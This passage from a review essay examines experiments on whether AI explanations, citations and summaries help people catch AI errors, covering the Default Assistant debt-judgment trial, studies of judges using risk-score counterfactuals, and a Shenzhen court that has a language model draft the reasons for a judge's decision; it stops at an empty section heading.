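People who feel they have understood an explanation can be wrong about where it came from and whether it helped. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most of them couldn't solve. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of which were wrong. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Four other groups of the same size also saw either the model's full reasoning trace (the intermediate text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument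 for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Explanations rated helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | not applicable |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
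| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Participants rated the one-sided argument as the best guide to how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written it afterward. They gave the lowest rating to the trace, the only text DeepSeek-R1 had produced while working on the problem.

The low rating for the trace also means that people do not always find longer text more convincing. Raw traces contain false starts and backtracking. In *ReTrace* (2025), an experiment that turned traces into diagrams, some participants reported more doubt after seeing a model repeatedly check itself. Participants understood the structure of the reasoning better with the diagrams, but they did not judge its correctness more accurately. They were right in 17 of 18 judgments with the raw text, and in 16 and 17 of 18 with the two kinds of diagram. With scores that high and so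 few judgments, the experiment could hardly have detected an improvement.

In a study by Palod and colleagues, all four kinds of explanation widened the gap between the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that people accepted. The gap was 6 points with the answer alone, about 15 with two of the explanations, and 21 with either the full trace or two-sided arguments. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the differences in how many they accepted could all be due to chance. Still, the two-sided format is worth testing on a larger scale, because people accepted the smallest share of wrong answers with it.

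People who feel they understand an explanation are sometimes more accurate too. In the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the AI's explanations got the highest ratings for clarity and perceived understanding, and the students who read them were also the most accurate. But people working with AI can misjudge how well they are doing. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarizes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues with LSAT-style problems. In one, people using a language model scored about 3 points higher than a comparison standard but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

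### What a short explanation can leave out

If extra length mostly adds confidence, the obvious remedy is to shorten explanations, but this could remove an exception that decides the case. In the debt example, a finding that cited only the complaint's payment date would be short and correctly sourced, but it would omit the account statement showing that the claim is too late.

People are poor at noticing that kind of gap. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested readers on reasoning with planted flaws and found omissions the hardest to detect. Unlike a false step, a missing one gives the reader nothing in the text to disagree with. Readers' trust also depended mostly on whether they agreed with the conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed.

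The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues could not measure the harm of leaving contrary evidence out of a short explanation. Its questions came with no file of such evidence, so a short explanation left out only some of the reasons for the answer. Their result therefore does not show that a court can shorten an explanation without losing anything.

### A short finding with support behind it

A designer can try to get the advantages of both short and long explanations by showing a brief finding and letting the reader open the support for it. The kind of support then matters a great deal. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the facts were wrong. A button beside each fact opened the whole article for one group, the three most relevant paragraphs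 for another, and an AI explanation for a third.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or confidence, so by those measures the AI explanation looks like an excellent way to save time. The acceptance rates reveal the problem. In the notation used earlier, where *a* and *b* are the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept, acceptance is 0.7*a* + 0.3*b* and accuracy is 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *b*). Solving for *b* gives

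*b* = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

People therefore accepted about 26% of the wrong answers with the whole article, 19% with the paragraphs and 60% with the AI explanation. Those with the AI explanation also accepted nearly every right answer, which kept their accuracy up. Irons and colleagues confirm that they were significantly worse at catching wrong answers than either other group.

Some of this damage came from the experiment's set-up. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that model to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected. An explanation from a model with neutral instructions might have misled fewer people.

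The three paragraphs also had a weakness, because the software found them by searching for text similar to the AI's answer, which can miss a passage that contradicts it. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy. For answers that drew on the whole article, such as its main finding, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than those with the AI explanation. They were also more accurate than those with the three paragraphs, but not significantly so. Although the researchers had not planned this comparison, it suggests that a judge could check a payment date from an excerpt but would need the full file to check a finding that depends on all of it.

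Breaking a long explanation into steps can also help readers judge whether it is correct. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates solutions to school math problems. One group read ordinary text. The others got the same reasoning as highlighted steps, lines of simple code or a diagram, with buttons to move through it. Readers of the plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, compared with 80.6% to 85.6% in the other groups, who were no slower.

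Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, however, so someone who rejected everything without reading would have scored 90%. A better measure is how often participants identified the step with the error, which was 66.1% with plain text and 79.3% to 85.2% with the other formats. Those formats also showed a summary of the problem's figures beside the solution, so the gain may have come from easier comparison rather than from the steps. Structure also saves time. In *Less or More* (2025), which tested explanations for very small screens, structured explanations delayed people's choices less than half as much as unstructured ones.

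Supporting evidence behind a link helps only the people who open it. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants who were given written explanations opened less of the evidence. Yet *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether or not they saw an explanation. People can therefore skip evidence they value when they are given an explanation.

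Showing people a full explanation doesn't guarantee that they read it. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) often did not read the explanations in detail, and paid more attention when the AI surprised them. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors after reading the relevant passage and 20% otherwise. Reviewers who read it in 80% of cases would catch 68% of errors, and those who read it in 60% would catch 56%. The same calculation applies whether the passage is behind a link or in the ninth paragraph of a long explanation, so the better format is the one that gets more people to read the passage. None of these experiments compared a long explanation with a short finding that linked to the same text.

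### Is there a best length?

Only one of these experiments points to a best length, and its task was judging short logic exercises. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals 15 exercises, each with a ChatGPT answer that included 42 to 150 words of analysis. Seven of the answers were wrong. The researchers then sorted the answers by length into short, medium and long thirds. Participants rejected an estimated 54% of the medium-length wrong answers, compared with 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones. Length made little difference for right answers.

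This is weak evidence for a rule about length. There were only two or three wrong answers at each of the three lengths, so one unusually easy exercise could have produced the peak. The uncertainty ranges for the three lengths also overlap. Friedman and colleagues didn't vary the length of the same answer, so the medium-length answers may have differed in ways besides length.

The errors were also unusual because the researchers changed only the conclusion and left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could catch the mistake by noticing that the two didn't match. In the debt example, the reasoning and the conclusion agree, and a reader can find the mistake only by checking the account statement.

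## Experiments with law students working on legal files

To find the mistake in the debt example, a reader has to open the account statement and know that the law allows four years. Crowdworkers are poor subjects for testing that kind of reading. When Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) piloted questions about lawsuits on an online labor platform for *Building a Better Lawyer*, workers rushed through the documents and got very few answers right, even when accuracy earned them more money. The team recruited law students instead, as have most researchers who test AI on realistic legal work.

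### Summaries and highlights of a complaint

The experiment used the commercial tool described earlier, which summarizes the complaint that opens a lawsuit in one sentence and highlights the words that most influenced the summary. The 206 students came from nine US law schools, and each read three complaints. One alleged race discrimination at a factory in Georgia, another alleged a breach of an agreement among the owners of a property company, and the third alleged that a collector tried to collect a debt it didn't own. The researchers randomly assigned students to see the summary, the highlights, both or neither.

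Students answered 20 multiple-choice questions about the complaints, such as the state where a debt collector had an address. They also rated whether each plaintiff should win and wrote a short explanation. The researchers measured correct answers and time, and checked whether using the AI shifted the ratings, although there was no legal reason for it to affect them. They measured effort by the length and reading level of the explanations and by how much wording students had copied from the complaint. They also recorded whether students scrolled to the end.

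Students without AI took about 22 minutes on average. Those with only highlights took under 16 minutes, 30% less, while those with only summaries were no faster than those without AI. Students with both saved some time, but apparently less than those with only highlights. Accuracy was between 85.4% and 87.7% in all four groups, and none of the other measures changed.

"No measured loss of quality" is a fair description, but the test for equal accuracy could rule out only differences of about 7 percentage points or more. A loss of 5 points, equal to one extra wrong answer per student, therefore remains possible.

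The students who gained most saw only the highlights. The highlights explain how the model arrived at its summary, but without the summary, these students could use them only as a reading aid. The effect of adding an explanation to an AI output shows in the comparison between students who saw the summary alone, who were right 87.7% of the time, and those who saw the summary with highlights, who were right 85.4% of the time. That difference was not significant.

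Partway through, the researchers began asking students how well they thought they had done, and 68 answered. On a five-point scale, students without AI rated themselves 3.5 on average, and those with both kinds of help rated themselves 4.1. The group that rated itself highest was the least accurate, as a skeptic of explanations would predict, but there were only about 17 ratings per group, and the differences in self-rating and accuracy could both easily be chance. Across all groups, students who rated themselves higher tended to be more accurate.

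The experiment can't show whether highlights help people catch bad summaries, because it included no bad summaries. The researchers chose only from the 58 complaints, out of 100, whose summaries two attorneys had both judged fit to publish.

### Why did the highlights save time?

The summaries didn't help, probably because they left out details the students needed. The one for the debt case mentions an attempt to collect a debt with false information, but a student who needs the collector's address or the statute that sets the damages still has to find it in the complaint. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that summaries might be more useful for other tasks, such as looking for relevant precedents.

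The success of the highlights is harder to explain. Students with highlights did no better on questions whose answers fell in shaded text, which suggests that the highlights did not help by pointing them to the answers. These students also made the same kinds of mistakes as everyone else. In *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*, the companion paper, the same team found that readers divided their time among the sections of a complaint in the same proportions with or without shading.

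Nielsen and colleagues think that students kept searching until they found each answer, which they could recognize when they saw it. If so, any help would save time rather than improve accuracy. This doesn't explain how the shading sped up the search. It may have given readers landmarks in a dense document, but nobody has tested that.

The kind of shading seems to matter. In an earlier study by Norkute and colleagues (2021), two legally trained employees checked the tool's summaries for correctness and style. Shading based on the model's attention weights cut their time from 148 seconds per complaint to 83, while shading the words that appeared in both the complaint and the summary saved no time. In interviews, the employees expressed more trust in the summaries when they had the attention-based shading. The study is rare in testing two explanations of the same AI output on legal professionals,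 but it had only two participants and did not score how well they checked. Faster checking and greater trust could be signs of either a good explanation or over-reliance.

### Reviewing debt claims with the Default Assistant

The Default Assistant trial did include AI errors. Before running it, Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment. In 4% they found a defect that should have prevented judgment altogether, such as a suit filed too late. In 10% the creditor had requested more than its complaint allowed, so the court should have reduced the award. Another finding was that 32% contained errors the creditor should have had to correct before judgment. With up to 30,000 such cases a year, 4% would amount to about 1,200 wrongful judgments.

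Court attorneys spend about four minutes on a case, while the trained law students who labeled the audit cases needed 14 minutes. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so the other side rarely points out a defect.

For the trial, the team recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training, which included practice cases and was designed with one of the court's research attorneys. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes for each, and marked whether each of seven legal requirements was satisfied. One group saw the assistant's recommendations, explanations and citations, while the other had the same files and checklist but no AI.

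With the assistant, accuracy on the average requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%. Time per requirement fell by 25.9%, or from about 5.8 to 4.3 minutes per case. Confidence rose by only 2.2 points on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with AI | AI alone | Time saved | Defects caught without and with AI |
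|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% | 29 and 31 of 32 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% | 11 and 12 of 14 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% | 13 and 12 of 19 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% | 3 and 3 of 6 |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% | no defects |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% | no defects |
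| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% | 11 and 17 of 18 |

The accuracy gains were statistically significant for the first three requirements, and the time savings were significant for all except the chain of ownership and the agreement to the debt.

Accuracy clearly rose among the law students while their confidence hardly changed, unlike in the visual puzzles described earlier, where explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. The unaided students rated their confidence at about 73 out of 100 but were right 88% of the time, so if anything they were too cautious. But these confidence ratings are averages over right and wrong answers, so they don't measure how confident students were when they accepted one of the assistant's mistakes, which is what would worry a court.

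### Which mistakes went away

An accuracy gain could mean students caught more defective claims or rejected fewer good ones. The published rates are enough to estimate how many mistakes of each kind there were among the 1,428 decisions in each group.

| | Students alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a requirement that the claim failed | 22 | 14 |
| Rejected a requirement that the claim met | 145 | 77 |
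| All mistakes | 167 | 91 |

Students with the assistant made about 76 fewer mistakes, including 68 fewer wrongful rejections. This benefits creditors with valid claims and a court that would otherwise send good papers back. But the audit had found the opposite problem, that the court approved claims it should have refused. On that problem, the assistant helped students catch eight more defects out of 89.

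Six of those eight came from one requirement, that the creditor's request must match its complaint. Accuracy on this requirement rose only from 90% to 91%, the smallest gain of any requirement, because students using the assistant caught 17 of the 18 defects instead of 11 but also wrongly rejected about 18 valid requests instead of 13. These defects inflate what a debtor is ordered to pay, so debtors benefited more from the assistant here than on any other requirement, despite the small change in accuracy.

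The assistant may affect the court's decisions differently. The court's attorneys seldom reject claims, so they have few wrongful rejections to eliminate. The students were much stricter. In cases the court had approved, students working without the assistant caught 8 of the 11 instances of defects serious enough to prevent judgment. Worledge and colleagues point out that this left little room for the assistant to improve detection, and that the assistant might help court staff more. This is plausible, but staff who are used to approving claims might also approve those that the assistant flags.

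### The students against the assistant alone

By the same calculation, the assistant alone made about 106 mistakes, students using it made 91, and students without it made 167. Students with the assistant did better than the assistant alone on six requirements and worse on one, the match between request and complaint. Worledge and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage for students with the assistant over the assistant alone, so the trial suggests complementary performance but does not establish it.

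In the reported results, students caught most but not all of the assistant's errors. Some of the errors they accepted were on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly, so the assistant had probably misled them.

The students caught most of the assistant's 106 errors, or at least 54. But they ended up with only about 15 fewer mistakes than the assistant, so they must have introduced at least 39 errors by overruling correct recommendations. A court that counted only the caught errors would overestimate the value of the human check.

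### What did the citations contribute?

The trial can't show which part of the AI's output produced the gain, because one group received a recommendation, a written explanation and citations together, while the comparison group had no AI.

The recommendations alone could have produced most of the improvement in accuracy. A student who accepted every recommendation without reading anything else would have been right about 93% of the time, compared with 88% for unaided students and 94% for those who used the assistant. Students did overrule some recommendations, so they were evidently checking something. They may have opened the citations, searched the file themselves or noticed something odd in the explanation. The paper doesn't report how often they opened a citation.

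To separate these effects, an experiment would need a group with recommendations only and another with recommendations and explanations but no citations. Distinguishing an error-detection rate of 60% from one of 75% takes roughly 150 AI errors per group. At this assistant's error rate, that means about 2,000 decisions, or 24 students with 12 cases each. A real trial would need somewhat more, because decisions by the same student or about the same case are not independent.

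The small number of defects also calls for caution. For the debtor's address, the share of defects that students caught fell from 68% to 63% with the assistant, a difference of one case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues analyzed a slightly different set of reviews in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, an earlier draft of the paper. In that draft, detection also fell for the written-off balance, from 82% to 76%, whereas in the later version it rose from 79% to 86%. Policy should not rest on a result that changes direction when a few cases enter or leave the sample. The overall gains in accuracy and speed were nearly the same in both versions.

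Sixty-six students with 12 cases each would produce 792 reviews, but the comparison uses 204 from each group, and the paper doesn't account for the rest. The website also marked any requirement left unfinished after 10 minutes as satisfied. About 94% of requirements were satisfied, so this default was usually correct, but it would have missed any defect the student hadn't yet assessed. Students averaged well under 10 minutes, so the rule probably affected few decisions.

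Time pressure in court could have a larger effect. Even with the assistant, students took slightly longer than the four minutes that court attorneys spend. Unaided reviewers held to four minutes would presumably miss more defects, which would increase the assistant's measured benefit. But reviewers using the assistant would also have less time to open citations and might accept more of its errors. The students also had an explicit checklist, which isn't part of the court's standard procedure and may improve accuracy by itself.

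### Why checklists suit citations

The assistant saved the most time, 30% to 34%, on requirements that made students search many pages for a particular fact, such as a payment date. It saved little time on the agreement to the debt, because students already knew where to look. Worledge and colleagues suggest that future tools should target tasks where people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one, which fits the verification-cost account.

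The chain of ownership was harder to check because a debt may pass through several buyers, and the reviewer has to establish that each sale followed from the one before. Citations can direct the reviewer to each document, but the reviewer still has to connect them. Both groups caught only three of the six defects, though six is too few to prove much.

Credibility is even harder to assess. Suppose a debtor testifies that her former husband opened the account in her name. The software could quote her testimony and the bank's records accurately, with a link to each. The judge could confirm both quotations in seconds, but that would not help determine whether she is telling the truth.

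Discretionary decisions have a similar problem, because no single fact settles them. A recommendation to detain someone might cite three missed hearings, all genuine, and omit the hospital record that explains one of them. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, calls this an error of omission, as distinct from an error of commission such as a misquoted source. Citations let readers check for misquoted sources, but not for omissions.

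A fixed list reduces this problem. The Default Assistant has to report on all seven requirements, so the reviewer will notice if it leaves one out, though it can still overlook evidence about a requirement. A research memo on an open legal question has no such list, so a reader can check every citation, find them all correct, and still not notice that the memo omits a controlling precedent.

### Other trials with legally trained people

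Most other experiments compare people who have an AI tool with people who don't. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of this kind, which gave some law students GPT-4 for realistic legal tasks. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

Newer tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026). The study compared working without AI to working with either Vincent AI, which grounds its answers in legal sources that the user can consult, or o1-preview, a reasoning model from OpenAI. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), which draws on the preprint, reports that 127 students completed six assignments and that both tools raised the overall quality of the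 work on four of them. The gains were about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI.

The gains were mainly in clarity, organization and professionalism. Evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed, except that o1-preview helped when students analyzed a single document. A judge may therefore receive a clerk's memo that is better written but no more reliable. The work done with o1-preview also contained 11 hallucinations, meaning invented facts or sources, compared with 3 for Vincent AI. Having sources at hand may have helped students using Vincent AI remove inventions, or the tool may have produced fewer of them. The trial doesn't show which explanation is right, because the two tools also used different models and Vincent AI supplied ready-made prompts.

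*Artificial intelligence and renegotiation of commercial lease contracts affected by pandemic-related contingencies* (Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that explains its recommendations to judges. Its model, trained on 557 decisions by 30 professional judges about invented cases, recommends how much to cut a shop's rent after a lockdown. The recommendations differed from the judges' decisions by an average of about 11 percentage points. SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs, attributed more than 71% of the prediction to three facts: the tenant's lost income, the support the tenant received and the monthly rent.

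The team also asked judges, lawyers, legal scholars and students to confirm that the model considered the right facts. Parton and colleagues write that the explanations can overcome objections to the opacity of AI. Overcoming those objections would not show that a judge would notice a bad recommendation, because the explanations would look just as orderly in a case where the model was 30 points off.

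Very few experiments have involved practicing lawyers. Worledge and colleagues mention one by Tan and others (2025) in which four software lawyers used AI to check dataset licenses. Tan and others found large time savings but did not quantify any change in accuracy.

Another randomized study, described in Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, looked at what people learn from working with AI. Bednar and colleagues had about 100 upper-level students complete a sequence of legal tasks. Students who used AI early in the process performed better later, even after losing access to it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* This is evidence against the fear that AI help necessarily weakens a lawyer's own reasoning, though the study covered a few tasks rather than years of use.

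None of these 2025 and 2026 trials gave lawyers or court clerks the same recommendations with different explanations, so none could isolate an explanation's effect on their decisions. Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, finds a wider gap in the research: existing studies measure how often particular legal tools fail, but there is no body of evidence on how likely users are to catch those failures. The Default Assistant trial partly fills this gap, for one tool and one kind of case.

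### From students to judges

How far these results apply to judges depends on the task. Posner and Saran note that students have some legal training but lack a judge's long experience. In the war crimes experiment, students followed precedent more closely than judges did, and sympathy for the defendant influenced them less. A recommendation that cites precedent might therefore persuade a student more than it would a judge who thinks the result is unjust.

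Nielsen and colleagues argue that students and judges have less room to differ when finding facts in a document than when deciding who should win. A payment date, for example, is the same for both. If they are right, the time saved on debt files is more likely to carry over to court staff than any finding about how students respond to bail or sentencing recommendations.

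## Studies of sitting judges

Judges are harder to recruit than students, and the few studies of how they use AI explanations are small. In the closest observation, Yacoby and colleagues watched eight US state judges work with counterfactuals. These were lists of single changes to a defendant's record that would have changed the recommendation. Four judges came from a state in the Mountain region and four from the Southwest, and they had spent between 3 and 26.5 years on the bench. All already worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, so only the counterfactuals were new to them.

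The researchers based the fictional defendants on real cases of men charged with nonviolent crimes in an Iowa county. For each defendant, the judge read the record, the risk scores and a recommendation on a scale from A (the least restrictive conditions) to F. The judge thought aloud and chose release conditions, then saw the counterfactuals and could revise the choice. Interviews lasted about an hour and covered 4.4 cases on average, for roughly 35 decisions in all.

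### Hypothetical changes read as facts

The counterfactuals appeared in red boxes, one for changes that would make the recommendation less restrictive and one for changes that would make it more restrictive. The judges almost always mistook them for new facts about the defendant. One judge saw a hypothetical record with one missed hearing instead of two and thought the defendant now had only one. When a case had both boxes, the supposed facts contradicted each other, and another judge asked, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?" A judge also asked what a hypothetical pending charge was for, although the formula gives every pending charge the same points. Yacoby and colleagues warn that detaining someone over a hypothetical conviction would probably violate that person's right to due process.

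Once the interviewers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges returned to their original decisions. One said the exercise would only leave them "more firmly convinced I was right." The researchers did not measure confidence, and this is a single remark, but it describes a judge becoming more confident after an explanation that contributed nothing to the decision.

After the first four interviews, the researchers suspected that their written tutorial was to blame. They gave the other four judges a live presentation with examples of how to use a counterfactual. For instance, a judge who thought one year of age shouldn't matter could check what the software would recommend if a 22-year-old defendant were 23. Nearly all of these judges could then explain counterfactuals correctly, but they still didn't use them when they had an actual case in front of them.

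One judge described two ways of using counterfactuals. If changing a single fact moved the recommendation by several steps, the judge would ask questions about the formula. The judge could also imagine using a counterfactual at a hearing, with lawyers present, when a defendant had missed a court date years ago but had since been through treatment. If the missed date no longer seemed important, the counterfactual would show what the software recommends without it.

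### Why did the judges set them aside?

Yacoby and colleagues think the cause is legal training rather than a lack of statistical knowledge. Law students learn to ask whether an injury would still have happened if the defendant had acted more carefully, which means imagining a change in the person's actions but not in their history. The counterfactuals changed the defendant's history, which nobody could alter by the time of the arrest, to reveal something about the formula. The judges looked in them for information about the defendant and found none.

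The paper also mentions employment discrimination cases, which don't fit this account well. In those cases, a court asks whether a manager would have made the same decision about a worker of another race or sex. The court varies the worker's profile to learn how the manager decides, just as a counterfactual varies the defendant's profile to show how the software decides. So judges do know this kind of reasoning. Perhaps they didn't use it because they are asked to rule on the manager's decision in a discrimination case, but not on the formula at a bail hearing.

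The set-up may also have contributed. The interviewers presented a new box and asked whether the judge wanted to revise, which would suggest to most people that something had changed. A counterfactual is most likely to be useful when a judge can check a fact on which the recommendation depends, but the judges in these interviews had no lawyer to question and no docket to consult.

The researchers planted no errors and had no answer key, so they could not tell whether ignoring the counterfactuals made any decision worse. The sample was also very small. Even if the eight judges had been chosen at random, the result would be compatible with as many as 31% of judges changing a decision after seeing counterfactuals (1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 0.31). The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited the judges through direct requests and referrals. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that judges might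 get more from a version that lets them ask about a particular change instead of reading a list.

### What the judges said about following the tool

Before seeing the counterfactuals, the judges explained how they used the ordinary recommendation. Most said they cared more about the charge and the record than about the scores. One said they never looked at the recommendations in court and considered the instrument "totally not valid for domestic violence cases." Another tended to follow the recommendation for consistency when it differed only slightly from their own view.

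One judge was generally skeptical of the scores but accepted them at the extremes, and went back to the individual risk factors only for scores of 3, 4 or 5. This saves time, but it would miss some serious mistakes. If a clerk merged two people's records, the defendant might get a 6 because of someone else's convictions, and this judge would be less likely to look closely at the risk factors.

One judge believed that the court had to follow the recommendations because researchers were evaluating the instrument. According to one of the paper's authors, who attended the training, the instructors had told judges that they kept full discretion, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it. A judge who feels obliged to follow the recommendations may not act on an explanation, even one that reveals a mistake.

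Another judge objected to a score of 2 for new criminal activity because the defendant, who was 20 or younger and had no record, faced only one charge. The judge had apparently read the score as a description of the current case, but it is a forecast, and the 2 probably reflected the defendant's age. Here, an experienced user had misunderstood a public formula, and a line showing the points for age would have answered the objection.

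These accounts may not match what the judges do in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konečni in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. They also cite Beebe's work on trademark disputes, where US federal courts claim to apply tests with up to thirteen factors but seem to use two. Judges may also have a motive to play down a tool's influence, since admitting it could make them look less independent.

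### Deciding first and getting the reasons afterward

*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2024) describes a court in Shenzhen, China, that has systematically used a language model to write judicial opinions. Liu and Li believe it may be the first court anywhere to do so. Unlike the American judges, who saw a recommendation before they decided, the Shenzhen judges make an initial decision before using the model. The model then writes reasons for that decision, and the judge revises them into the final judgment.

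In this arrangement, the AI makes no recommendation, so the judge can't over-rely on it in the usual sense, but the judge's own mistakes may go uncorrected. Liu and Li draw on behavioral research to argue that the process may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believed.

Having to write reasons can expose a bad decision, because a judge who can't justify the conclusion from the evidence has to reconsider it. In *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen quote a UK judge who considered it critical to "think through the result in a human way" when writing a judgment. A model that supplies the reasons on request removes some of that work. Liu told the University of Hong Kong's magazine, HKU Bulletin (*Technology in the Courtroom*, 2025), that it is easy to direct a model to write anything, which might reduce self-reflection.

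A fluent draft can also look like independent support. How much it should raise the judge's confidence depends on how easily the model could have defended a wrong decision:

odds after the draft = odds before × P(convincing draft | decision right) / P(convincing draft | decision wrong)

Suppose a judge is 70% sure that a tenant should win. If the model can write convincing reasons for 95% of right decisions and 90% of wrong ones, a convincing draft should raise the judge's confidence only to 71%. If a colleague who studied the file separately agrees with 80% of the judge's right decisions and 30% of the wrong ones, the colleague's agreement should raise it to 86%. A judge who treats the draft like the colleague's opinion therefore ends up 15 points too confident.

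Liu and Li ran an experiment with real judges and describe its evidence as mixed, so reinforcement in judges remains plausible but not established. One test would have two groups of judges reach an initial decision on the same file. One group would then write its own reasons, while the other would receive a draft. Both would then get a late document that undermines the decision. If drafts entrench beliefs, the judges who received them should change their minds less often.

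Liu and Li expect the order to stay the same however good AI becomes, because judges remain accountable for judgments. That doesn't follow, since a judge can be accountable for a decision that software effectively made. Liu himself has since warned, in guidelines on AI agents written with Meng, the Shenzhen court and others, that judges' core powers could be "hollowed out" (*司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, Meng and Liu, 2026). Heavy workloads add to the risk. Each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, or about three per working day, according to Shenzhen court figures reported by Zheng (2026).

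### What judges and legal experts ask for

Solovey and colleagues held three one-hour focus groups in 2025 with 12 UK judges, including five Supreme Court justices. Several of the judges had tried asking a chatbot about cases they knew well. In one instance, it invented citations and summarized the relevant case as deciding the opposite of what it had decided, all in plausible language. The judge noticed because the case was familiar. One participant could imagine using AI for legal research if the system drew on authoritative sources and linked to them, so that a reader could immediately see that they were genuine. Such links would have exposed the invented citations immediately, but a judge who didn't know the case would still have had to read it to discover that the summary was backward.

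Another participant worried that people would stop going to the source documents. A judge who browses the case papers, rather than following links to selected passages, may "come across something that doesn't fit" without looking for it.

The tasks judges would delegate to AI depended on their court. Some would happily let it set out the facts in appeals, where they are usually settled, but a county court judge put fact-finding "very much on the human side of the boundary." Another judge wanted AI to turn the paperwork into a short summary with a suggested answer, and thought this would save 10% of their time.

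One participant hoped that AI would reduce confirmation bias in document searches, because "The AI doesn't know what you think the answer is." That could be true of a system that searches the file before the judge has given an opinion, but not of the model in Shenzhen, which receives the judge's decision.

German judges are similarly divided. For *Cui bono?*, Dhungel and Heine (2024) interviewed 20 of them about how AI might change the courts by 2040. The judges disagreed about whether AI would affect their independence and whether its decisions should take precedence over human ones if they were better, but their views leaned positive overall. The interviews concerned AI in general, so they provide little evidence about which explanations would help.

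In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts about explanations through a questionnaire and follow-up interviews. The example was a credit decision under European data protection law, not a court case. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they lacked information. Adding text to supply the missing information could easily make the explanations even harder to understand.

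These are preferences, and none of the researchers checked whether meeting them would help anyone catch more errors. It might not, because people don't always use what they value, as the fact-checking experiment showed.

### Does experience protect judges from a misleading number?

Research on anchoring, the pull of a number someone has just seen, gives reason to doubt the common objection that experiments on lay people don't apply to judges because judges are trained to resist bad advice. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, gave hypothetical cases to more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges imposed shorter sentences when they had to state them in months rather than years. They awarded more compensation when they knew the law capped such awards, and a plaintiff's mention of an award on a "court TV show" also influenced them.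 The order in which they saw criminal cases affected their sentences too.

The experiments didn't involve AI, and the numbers differed from a risk score. An award on television has no bearing on what the plaintiff's injury is worth, whereas a valid risk score is informative and a judge should sometimes follow it. The experiments therefore don't establish how far a judge would follow a wrong AI recommendation. They also don't show that judges are as easily influenced as lay people, which would require giving both groups the same cases. They do show that experience on the bench doesn't make a person immune to such influence. The closest parallel among AI tools is software that recommends an amount, such as a sentence or a rent reduction.

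Judges can override a software recommendation and still move toward it. Suppose a judge would have imposed 24 months, sees a recommendation of 12 and settles on 18. The judge has overridden the recommendation, but it still cut the sentence by six months. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi read the field evidence on risk scores as reassuring because judges often override the recommendations, but counting overrides misses this effect. To detect it, researchers need the judge's answer from before the recommendation, or a comparison group that never saw one.

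### The trial that nobody has published

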